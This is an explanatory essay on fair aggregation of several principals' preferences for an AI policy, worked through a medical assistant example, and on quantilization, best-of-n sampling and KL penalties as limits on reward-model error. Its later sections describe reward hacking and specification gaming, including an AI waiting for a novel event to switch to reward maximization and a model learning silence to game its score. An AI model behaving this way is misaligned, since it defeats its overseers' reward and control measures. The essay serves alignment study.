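The medical example has only one situation, so every policy is a point in the triangle of lotteries over Answer, Refer and Refuse. The lotteries that the patients like less than always choosing Refer fill 60% of the triangle's area, so Refer beats 60% of all lotteries for them. It also beats 60% for the regulator, and every other lottery for the clinicians.

For a principal who values the three actions at 0, m and 1, a lottery with expected utility v beats the share

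F(v) = v² / m if v is at most m

F(v) = 1 − (1 − v)² / (1 − m) if v is at least m

All three principals have m = 0.6. If the patients' utilities triple, the same lotteries are still worse than Refer, so the share stays at 60%. When the designer added up utilities, the same change made Answer win.

### Occupancy measures

When there are several situations, or states, a policy's occupancy measure d(s, a) is how often the AI is in state s and takes action a. Suppose 70% of questions are about doses and the assistant answers 60% of those. The occupancy of answering a dose question is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.7 recovers the policy's 60% chance of answering a dose question. A second version of the measure gives later steps less weight.

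If R(s, a) is a principal's reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's average reward is

Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

When actions affect what happens next, some tables of frequencies are impossible, because the AI must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The possible tables form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. Average reward is linear in the frequencies d, so the policies that a principal likes less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The principal's rank for the policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume on that side.

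Computers can estimate volumes efficiently. Listing the deterministic policies and letting each principal rank them would be impractical, because with 243 states and six actions there are about 10¹⁸⁹ of them.

### A guarantee for every principal

A policy is q-quantile fair if every principal likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q = 1/e, or about 37%, always exists, regardless of the number of principals.

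The policy they use is the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each principal, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form such a cut, so at least 1/e of all policies are no better. With ℓ pairs of states and actions, the exact guarantee is

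((ℓ − 1) / ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

This is 4/9 for three actions and falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows. In the medical example, the centroid is the even lottery, which beats 47% of lotteries for each principal.

No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are ℓ actions and ℓ principals, each of whom dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the rest. Any lottery gives at least one principal's worst action a probability of 1/ℓ or more. For that principal, the lottery matches or beats at most the share of alternatives given above. This example corrects the one in the paper, which gives each principal a different favourite action. In the paper's example, a lottery with equal probabilities would beat about 63% of alternatives for every principal when ℓ is large, so it doesn't prove the point.

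The centroid does not depend on what the principals want, so it is a poor policy to deploy. The max-quantile rule selects the policy with the highest q. The search for this policy tries a value of q, computes the reward each principal would need, and uses linear programming to check whether one policy can give everyone that much. It then raises or lowers q based on the result. In the medical example, the rule selects the policy of always referring, with q = 60%.

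The idea comes from dividing items that can't be split, where guarantees are harder to prove. Each of n people compares their bundle with a random one that includes each item with probability 1/n. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) shows that if the Erdős Matching Conjecture in combinatorics is true, everyone can get a bundle at least as good as 1/(2e) of random bundles, or about 18%. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raises this to 1/e, assuming a "rainbow" version of the conjecture. It also proves, without any conjecture, that everyone can match 99.6% of random bundles if each item appears with probability only 1/(250n). That comparison is much less demanding, since with ten people each item would appear in only about one in 2,500 random bundles.

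### Vetoes for groups

Quantile fairness protects individual principals. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, also protects groups by letting x% of the principals veto x% of the policies. A group that makes up a fraction g of the principals blocks a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it make up more than a fraction 1 − g of all policies. The core consists of the policies that no group blocks.

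In the medical example, a single principal can block a lottery if it prefers more than two thirds of all lotteries to it, and a pair can block it if both prefer the same lotteries to it and these make up more than one third of the total. The regulator blocks always answering because it prefers every other lottery. The patients and clinicians together block the even lottery because both prefer the same 41% of lotteries to it. Nobody blocks always referring. The patients and the regulator each prefer only 40% of lotteries to it, and they have none of these in common.

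To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues have the n principals take turns removing the policies they like least from those that remain. Each principal removes up to slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies are always left.

As with random sampling, a single regulator among a million patients would have almost no say, because it could veto only a millionth of the alternatives. The max-quantile rule has the opposite problem, because it gives a single patient with unusual wishes as much protection as everyone else combined.

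### Approval and Borda

The designer can also count approvals. In α-approval, a principal approves a policy if it beats at least a share α of all policies. With α = 0.9, the principal approves the top 10% of policies, and with α = 1, only the optimal ones.

The choice of α strongly affects the result in the medical example. At α = 0.6, all three principals approve always referring. At α = 0.9, each principal requires an expected utility of at least 0.8. The winner is then an even split between Answer and Refer, which the patients and clinicians approve. The regulator's expected utility is only 0.3, and it prefers this lottery to just 15% of the others. At α = 1, each principal approves only its favourite action, so all three actions tie.

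If α is at most 1/e, some policy has everyone's approval, and a computer can find it efficiently. If α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. The proof uses principals who each want two binary choices to go a particular way and whose reward is the sum of the two probabilities. A policy beats more than 7/8 of the alternatives for such a principal only if this sum exceeds 1.5, so both probabilities must exceed one half. The designer could then round the policy to definite choices without losing any approvals, so finding the best policy is at least as hard as finding the best definite choices, which is a known hard problem. At α = 1, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a fraction 1/√n of the largest possible number of approvals. Practical software can still solve moderate cases, using one yes-or-no variable per principal.

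The Borda version adds up the principals' shares. RLHF applies the same voting rule to responses instead of policies. The policy of always referring scores 0.6 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.2, the highest total in the example. Any q-quantile fair policy scores at least q with each of the n principals, for a total of at least qn. Since no policy can total more than n, a q-quantile fair policy gets at least a fraction q of the highest Borda total. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the exact Borda winner is NP-hard but leave the question open.

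### Monitoring warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Unvisited warehouses tend to get worse. Every visit gives each principal a penalty of 1, and an unattended incident gives a much larger penalty to the principals who value that warehouse. The researchers multiplied each principal's penalties by a random factor, so their rewards had very different scales.

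In one setting, five principals each valued a different warehouse, and in the other, ten valued random subsets of warehouses. The researchers estimated the shares from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten simulated cases. They scaled each principal's reward from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. The Gini index is 0 if all the principals do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their rewards, so higher is better.

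| Rule | Gini, 5 principals | Nash welfare, 5 principals | Gini, 10 principals | Nash welfare, 10 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest total reward) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (highest minimum reward) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
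| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignored one principal. Plurality, which is approval with α = 1, gave one principal their ideal policy and ignored nearly everyone else. The max-quantile rule produced the most equal outcomes in both settings.

This clearly shows that scale can distort a sum, but the random factors put the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at a disadvantage from the start. A stronger comparison would have applied both rules to rewards scaled from 0 to 1. In the medical example, maximizing the lowest scaled utility also selects the policy of always referring, without computing any volumes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a simpler method, which scales each stakeholder's utility weights and averages them, and acknowledges that someone must choose a common scale.

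The approval rules also rely partly on sums. Many policies can tie for the most approvals, and the experiment used total reward to break ties. As α approaches 0, everyone approves nearly everything, so the result approaches the utilitarian policy.

### Information about each principal

Alamdari and colleagues call their approach ordinal because it uses only how each principal ranks policies. But a ranking of all lotteries contains as much information as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Refer beats 60% of lotteries for the patients because they value it at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they valued it at 0.9, it would beat 90%, even though they would still rank the three actions in the same order.

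The designer therefore has to know each principal's rewards up to scale. Alamdari and colleagues assume that an AI can infer them accurately by watching each principal act, but seeing an optimal policy isn't enough to infer them. For example, if the patients always choose Answer, Refer could beat anywhere from 0% to 100% of lotteries, depending on the patients' rewards.

We can learn much more from a soft policy. Under the softmax rule, the patients' reported lottery puts Refer 61% of the way from Refuse to Answer in utility, so Refer beats 61% of lotteries. The unknown β, which gave some principals more weight than others in the logarithmic pool, has no effect here. Shares of policies are therefore a natural way to combine reported lotteries, provided the principals follow the softmax rule. Small probabilities still matter, though. A report of (0.65, 0.3, 0.05) would raise the share to 70%.

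Blair and Larson remove the effect of scale differently. They treat the probability that a person's language model gives a text as that person's utility for it, and choose the lottery over texts that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every lottery, so the best lottery doesn't change. This lottery also guarantees that no group can use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. On the medical assistant's reported lotteries, this method has the assistant always refer.

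None of these scale-free methods makes honesty optimal. For example, if the patients claim that Refer is worth only 0.4 to them, the max-quantile rule answers 9% of questions and refers the rest, which raises their true expected utility from 0.60 to 0.63. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule in their framework is strategyproof. With only one situation and at least three actions, Hylland's theorem already implies this for all rules that always pick a unanimous favourite, except random dictatorship. Alamdari and colleagues expect manipulation to be difficult when the AI infers rewards from behaviour, because a principal would have to act misleadingly in just the right way, but principals who report three numbers don't face this difficulty.

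### Duplicated actions

Suppose an engineer lists two wordings of an answer as separate actions, and every principal is indifferent between them. Nothing the principals care about has changed, but there are now four actions, and a larger share of the possible lotteries put most of their probability on answering. Refer now beats only 0.6² = 36% of lotteries for the patients, but 1 − 0.4² = 84% for the regulator.

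The max-quantile rule then shifts the policy in the patients' favor. Instead of always referring, the assistant answers 27% of questions and refers 73%. The patients' expected utility rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and the regulator's falls from 0.60 to 0.44. With ten wordings, Refer would beat only 0.6% of lotteries for the patients. Whoever writes the list of actions can therefore influence the result without misreporting anyone's wishes.

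The same problem affects reward models trained on comparisons, because language models often produce many versions of one answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-copies therefore share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In a test with simulated annotators and descriptions of Paris, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly affected the scores under the weighted method. A designer could similarly draw random lotteries over Answer, Refer and Refuse first, then divide Answer's probability between its wordings, which would restore Refer's 60%. Both methods require someone to decide which actions count as nearly the same.

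*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) avoids computing volumes by having models of individual annotators vote on a sample of responses. It uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Freedman chose this method because adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the outcome.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that copies should sometimes count. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a rule that ignores copies lets a slight majority choose the insult. The paper extends the proportional veto core by replacing volume with a probability distribution over statements, such as a language model's output. The minority can then veto the insult because the model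 rarely produces it. The argument is convincing when frequencies reflect what a population would say, but much less so when they reflect how an engineer happened to list the actions.

The method also needs far less information than a reward function. It samples statements from the distribution and asks randomly chosen voters, one at a time, to strike out the remaining statement they like least, until one is left. The number of questions depends on the precision required, not the number of voters. In tests with voters simulated by GPT-5 mini, a closely related veto rule used only 20 of 100 voters and 20 of 100 statements. On abortion, each group's veto power would have had to be 0.08 percentage points smaller, on average, for the rule's choice to survive every group's veto. The figure was 0.75 points for Borda and 8.65 for plurality, which did worse than a random statement (6.09). The veto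 rule was designed for this measure, so its lead is unsurprising, but Borda's second place suggests that a familiar voting rule may often be good enough.

The distribution now determines how much each group can veto, and Chooi and colleagues say it must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base language model, a model tuned for neutrality, or statements written from the perspectives of randomly drawn voters. For a medical assistant, the patients and the regulator would first have to agree on what range of behaviour is ordinary.

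## Quantilization from the principals' own policies

A distribution over ordinary behaviour can also limit how far an AI departs from what people would do. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer. It samples from the best-ranked fraction q of a trusted base distribution instead of choosing the single best action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, which limits the harm that mistakes in the ranking can do. The principals' pooled distributions can serve as the base, but one reckless report then raises the limit on how likely the AI is to act recklessly, which affects everyone.

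### Ranking and sampling

A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by q and sample from the result.

Suppose the base is the linear pool of the medical assistant's principals, (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), and q is 0.5. A model trained on helpfulness ratings ranks Answer first, then Refer, then Refuse. The quantilizer keeps all of Answer's 0.33 and 0.17 of Refer's 0.40. Dividing by 0.5 gives about (0.67, 0.33, 0). The assistant would follow the pool if q were 1 and always answer if q were 1/3 or below.

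Only the order of the estimates matters. If a bug gave Answer an estimated utility of 1,000 instead of 1, the assistant would behave the same way. A bug that changed the order could do harm, but only within the limit that q sets.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to lower cancer rates and finds it can do so by giving people another fatal disease. A maximizer might choose this plan if its utility function left out the other disease. If the base consists of what people would do, a quantilizer will almost never choose the plan, because people almost never would. MIRI uses the same argument against an old objection to satisficing, that an agent looking for a good enough plan might build a maximizer to carry it out. A quantilizer would be at most 1/q times as likely to build one as an agent that sampled from the base.

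### The cost bound

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the estimated utility leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Let b be the base and Q the quantilizer's lottery. Step 3 gives no action more than b(a)/q, so

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a) · c(a)

This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know the costs. If each answer has a hidden cost of 3 and the other actions have none, the average cost is 1 under the base distribution and 2 under the quantilizer, which is exactly the limit for q = 0.5.

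No strategy that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base's has a higher estimated utility than the quantilizer. If t is the largest factor by which a strategy raises any action's probability, and all the hidden cost lies on that action, the strategy's expected cost is t times the base's. A strategy with the guarantee must therefore keep every factor at or below 1/q. The quantilizer raises the probability of the best-ranked actions by exactly 1/q until it has used up all the probability, which gives the highest estimated utility possible within that limit. A strategy that uses an action with zero probability in the base has no guarantee at all.

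The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose each answer has a hidden cost of 8 and each refusal has a hidden benefit of 10, perhaps because it sends some patients to hospital in time. These cancel out in the base. The quantilizer doubles the share of answers and drops the refusals, so its average hidden cost is 5.3. If both numbers were a hundred times as large, the base would still break even, but the quantilizer's average hidden cost would be 533. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying the base exactly has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base or maximizing the estimated utility, depending on the numbers.

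Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as unwanted. Quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations did better on all three tasks than systems trained to maximize the score. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and on a driving task. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The poor pinball result may be partly due to lack of data, since the best 1% of 380 recorded games is only about four games.

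### The principals' lotteries as the base

If the base is a linear pool with weights wᵢ, its expected cost is the weighted average of what the principals' own lotteries pᵢ would cost. The bound becomes

expected cost ≤ (1/q) · Σ wᵢ · (expected cost of following pᵢ)

Suppose the assistant can also write a new prescription by itself, a fourth action called Prescribe. Each prescription does 100 units of hidden harm, and the other actions do none. The clinicians and the regulator each give Prescribe a probability of 0.001, the patients give it 0.9, and all three split the rest equally among the other actions. The expected harm is 90 under the patients' lottery and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is about 30, so q = 0.5 limits expected harm to about 60. If the ranking mistakenly puts Prescribe first, the assistant reaches this limit by prescribing about 60% of the time. With q at 0.3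 or below, it would always prescribe. A designer who distrusts some of the reports therefore needs a q well above those principals' share of the weight.

The designer could instead quantilize each principal's lottery separately and then average the results. The patients' part would always prescribe, but it would control only a third of the assistant's actions, so Prescribe would get 33% instead of 60%. The bound above still applies. By Taylor's optimality result, the estimated utility can't be higher than with the pooled base, and it is often lower.

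A logarithmic base gives more protection in this example, because the clinicians and the regulator almost veto Prescribe. Its general guarantee is weaker, however. A geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic one, but the logarithmic pool then divides by Z, the sum of the geometric averages, so the bound becomes

expected cost ≤ (1/(q · Z)) · Σ wᵢ · (expected cost of following pᵢ)

Z was 0.82 for the original three principals, which makes little difference. It was only 0.29 for the two principals who agreed on refusing 10% of questions but otherwise wanted opposite things, and their logarithmic pool refused 35%. If refusing has a hidden downside and the ranking puts it first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 refuses 69% of the time with the logarithmic pool as its base and 20% with the linear pool.

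Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed a pool for groups in which some members may be unsafe and nobody knows which. For each output, it averages only the s lowest of the k probabilities that the members assign, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An output therefore needs support from more than k − s members to become likely. With s = 2 and the reports above, the three pools compare as follows:

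| Base | Prescribe in the base | Prescribe after quantilizing, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30% | 60% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Average of the two lowest probabilities | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Kalai and colleagues sample from this pool with consensus sampling, which draws an output from the linear pool and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the k members assign to it, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest members, for any definition of "unsafe". In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in every picture. A plain mixture would use that source a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one of its pictures, and it abstained on 37%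 of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

The method needs the safe members to overlap, and even harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up to this work, also identifies and excludes members that seem unsafe for a task. For principals, the more serious problem is that disagreement doesn't show that anyone is unsafe. On the original reports, averaging the two lowest probabilities gives (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), so refusals fall from 27% to 17% because only the regulator wants many of them. A rule that protects patients by limiting a reckless principal's influence also limits the influence of a regulator who is the only one to see a danger.

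### Strategic reports

Quantilizing gives principals new reasons to exaggerate. With the linear base, q = 0.5 and the ranking Answer > Refer > Refuse, honest reports give the patients an expected utility of 0.87. If the patients instead report (1, 0, 0), the base becomes (0.47, 0.30, 0.23), the assistant answers 93% of the time, and their expected utility rises to 0.97.

The regulator has less power here. Honest reports give it an expected utility of 0.20, because the quantilizer drops every refusal. If the regulator reports that it wants only refusals, the assistant still never refuses, but it answers a little less and refers a little more, which raises the regulator's expected utility to 0.24. With a logarithmic base, the regulator can gain much more. It can report 0.001 for Answer and 0.399 for Refer, which cuts answers from 64% to 17% and raises its expected utility from 0.22 to 0.50.

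The choice of ranking matters even more than these misreports. If the designer ranks the actions by the principals' total utility, Refer comes first, and the quantilizer's lottery is (0.20, 0.80, 0). Honest reports then give the regulator 0.48. But adding the principals' utilities requires a common unit, while under a ranking by helpfulness the regulator's wishes affect only the base.

### Best-of-n sampling

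Developers of language models often use a simpler method called best-of-n sampling. They draw n responses from a model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A response can be returned only if one of the n draws produced it, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-n sampling therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

In the medical example, best-of-2 gives (0.56, 0.37, 0.07), and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives (0.67, 0.33, 0). Best-of-n returns a poorly ranked action when all n draws are poor. With n = 10 and many possible responses, its choice averages the 91st percentile of the base, while that of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th.

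Best-of-n also stays closer to the base on average than a quantilizer does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 this bound is 3.6, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach log 100, or 4.6.

Increasing n eventually does harm if the reward model makes mistakes. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 finding by Dubois and co-authors that performance fell once n exceeded 16 when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Real annotators disagree at about that rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning n to stop at the "hacking threshold", the point at which true reward stops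 rising.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this decline. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the base. A squared error is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it too. Under best-of-n, the average squared error is at most n · ε², and the typical error is at most √n · ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is at most 0.2 for n = 16 and 0.5 for n = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow at this rate. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

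They propose an alternative that makes a response's probability proportional to

b(a) · max(0, r(a) − λ)

where r is the reward model's score and λ is a cutoff. Probabilities rise in a straight line above the cutoff, whereas a quantilizer raises all the kept actions equally. This method also limits how much more likely any response can become, and drawing more samples never takes it below its guarantee. The best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε, which this method achieves, while best-of-n in general manages only ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, these are 0.001 and 0.01 apart from constants. Unlike a quantilizer, the method depends on the sizes of the scores, so a bug that gave one response a score of 1,000 could change the result.

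### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Training with a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base on average, so a rare action can still become far more likely. Suppose the base takes a catastrophic action once in a million cases. Raising this to once in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the chance of catastrophe, even though its divergence can be as high as 0.69 nats.

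Ichihara and colleagues describe what a KL penalty does protect against. If the penalty is (1/β) · KL, the trained policy has the best worst-case reward over all errors Δ that satisfy

Σ b(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1

For a one-in-a-million action, this allows an error of at most 13.8/β. A quantilizer's bound covers much larger errors on rare actions. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is 1, a one-in-a-million action can have a hidden cost of up to a million. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise cites an argument that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent a model from exploiting its reward model.

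*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can go when the score is the true utility plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base policy. Raising the chance of an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the base of 0.01 nats. Raising the chance of an error above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By targeting ever more extreme errors in this way, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with a KL divergence close to zero and be no more useful than the base.

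If true utility has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.03, so the catastrophic policy wasn't available. They caution that errors probably aren't independent of utility, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

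A quantilizer can't use the tiny adjustments in this construction, but heavy-tailed errors can still make it useless. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting only cases that score above t, which is what a quantilizer does when it keeps the top fraction q. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true utility of the selected cases falls back to the base's average as t rises, because almost all the top cases scored high through error.

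When the error in the score isn't independent of the true goal, selecting by score can do worse than sampling from the base distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the true goal averages 1 and large errors are most common where the goal is close to zero. In one version, the top 0.01% of cases by score have an average goal of about 0.0001. The loss is small compared with the quantilizer's limit because the goal can't fall below zero, but a designer who chose a tiny q to get the best results would end up close to the lowest possible value.

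### Uncertainty about the base

Three principals can report a lottery over three actions directly. For open-ended conversations, the designer has to train a model to imitate what they would want, and the cost bound is then relative to the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an AI can stay close to the imitation and still be far from the person it imitates. If a trusted person never takes an action and the imitation takes it 1% of the time, the imitation is very close to the person in KL divergence. An AI that also takes the action 1% of the time matches the imitation perfectly, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

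They argue that careful imitators are especially vulnerable in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximizes the AI's reward. Earlier data can't count against this explanation, because the event hasn't happened. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than ordinary human behaviour, it gets about a millionth as much weight. An AI trained with a KL limit can wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward with only a modest increase in KL divergence. More training data barely helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

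Quantilizing whole policies would limit the damage in this case. With q = 0.01, the probability of the one-in-a-million policy could rise to at most one in 10,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the policy is, and the designer can no longer say that the principals would never follow it.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a "teacher" to get cheerful replies from a "student", limiting the teacher's total KL divergence from the Mixtral base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing back, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence at the start used most of the KL allowance, and staying silent used little more. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the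 time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) has such a silent teacher, so the AI had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. The experiment shows an AI exploiting simple behaviour in its base model, but does not show one waiting a long time for an unprecedented event.

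Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A quantilizer can use these probabilities as its base as long as they add up to at least q, and the cost bound then also holds relative to the person's actual policy. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues think a collection of trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on such a collection where a catastrophe is possible.

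### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q applies to each decision, so it can compound when harm requires several decisions. Suppose raising a patient's dose once is harmless but raising it five days in a row is dangerous, and the base policy has a 10% chance of raising it each day. The chance of five increases in a row is one in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can double the chance each day, which makes five increases 32 times as likely. For ten increases in a row, the factor would be 1,024. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper already recognized that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

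If the total harm is the sum of the harm from separate questions, and one decision doesn't affect the next, the total is still at most 1/q times the base's. Otherwise the designer can quantilize whole plans, which restores the factor of 2 for the five days together. But the quantilizer must then rank complete plans in advance, and it gains less because keeping the best half of all five-day plans is far less selective than keeping the best half of actions every day.

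### Choosing q

The theory gives no value for q. A designer who knew the base's average hidden cost, k, could choose the q that maximizes the quantilizer's estimated utility minus k/q, its guaranteed performance. With estimated utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for Answer, Refer and Refuse, the best choice depends on k:

| Base's hidden cost, k | Best q | Resulting lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |
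| 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.45, 0.55, 0 |
| Above 0.57 | 1 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 |

A q of one half is never the only best choice in this example. Choosing q by this calculation also loses one of quantilization's advantages, which is that sampling needs only a ranking. The calculation requires the sizes of the utilities, measured in the same unit as a cost that the designer has by definition left out.

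### Trusting the base and improving on it

The cost bound is relative to the base distribution, so any flaws in that distribution carry over to the quantilizer. If clinicians' answers cause serious harm once in 100,000 questions, an assistant that handles ten million questions with q = 0.1 could cause serious harm 1,000 times. Different clinicians' mistakes are also partly independent, whereas copies of one assistant may all repeat the same mistake. A quantilizer could also concentrate on whichever ordinary actions do the most damage when many systems take them at once.

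The lotteries that principals report are a less reliable base than a record of what people have done. Years of practice give some evidence about what happens when clinicians answer 30% of dose questions themselves. A report that an AI should answer 30% of them only expresses a preference about a system that may never have answered any. Following it could cause serious harm that the principals didn't foresee, even if they were all sincere and careful. The designer could instead use observed clinical behaviour as the base and the principals' reports to rank the actions, but this works only for actions that clinicians already take.

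A cautious base also limits what the AI can achieve. If one in a million of the base's responses contains an excellent solution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Finding it reliably requires a q of about a millionth, which raises the limit on expected harm to a million times the base's. Huang and colleagues prove that every method that uses an imperfect reward model to select from a base faces a similar limit, which depends on how often the base produces good responses.

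Being more selective also brings diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, in a model where true rewards follow a bell curve, even perfect selection from n responses gains at most √(2 · log n) standard deviations on average. It also proves that a pessimistic selection rule can do better than best-of-n in this setting. If a quantilizer's estimates follow a bell curve, the top 1% of the base distribution averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.01% averages 4.0. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.01% multiplies the limit on expected harm by 100 and the estimated gain by about 1.5.
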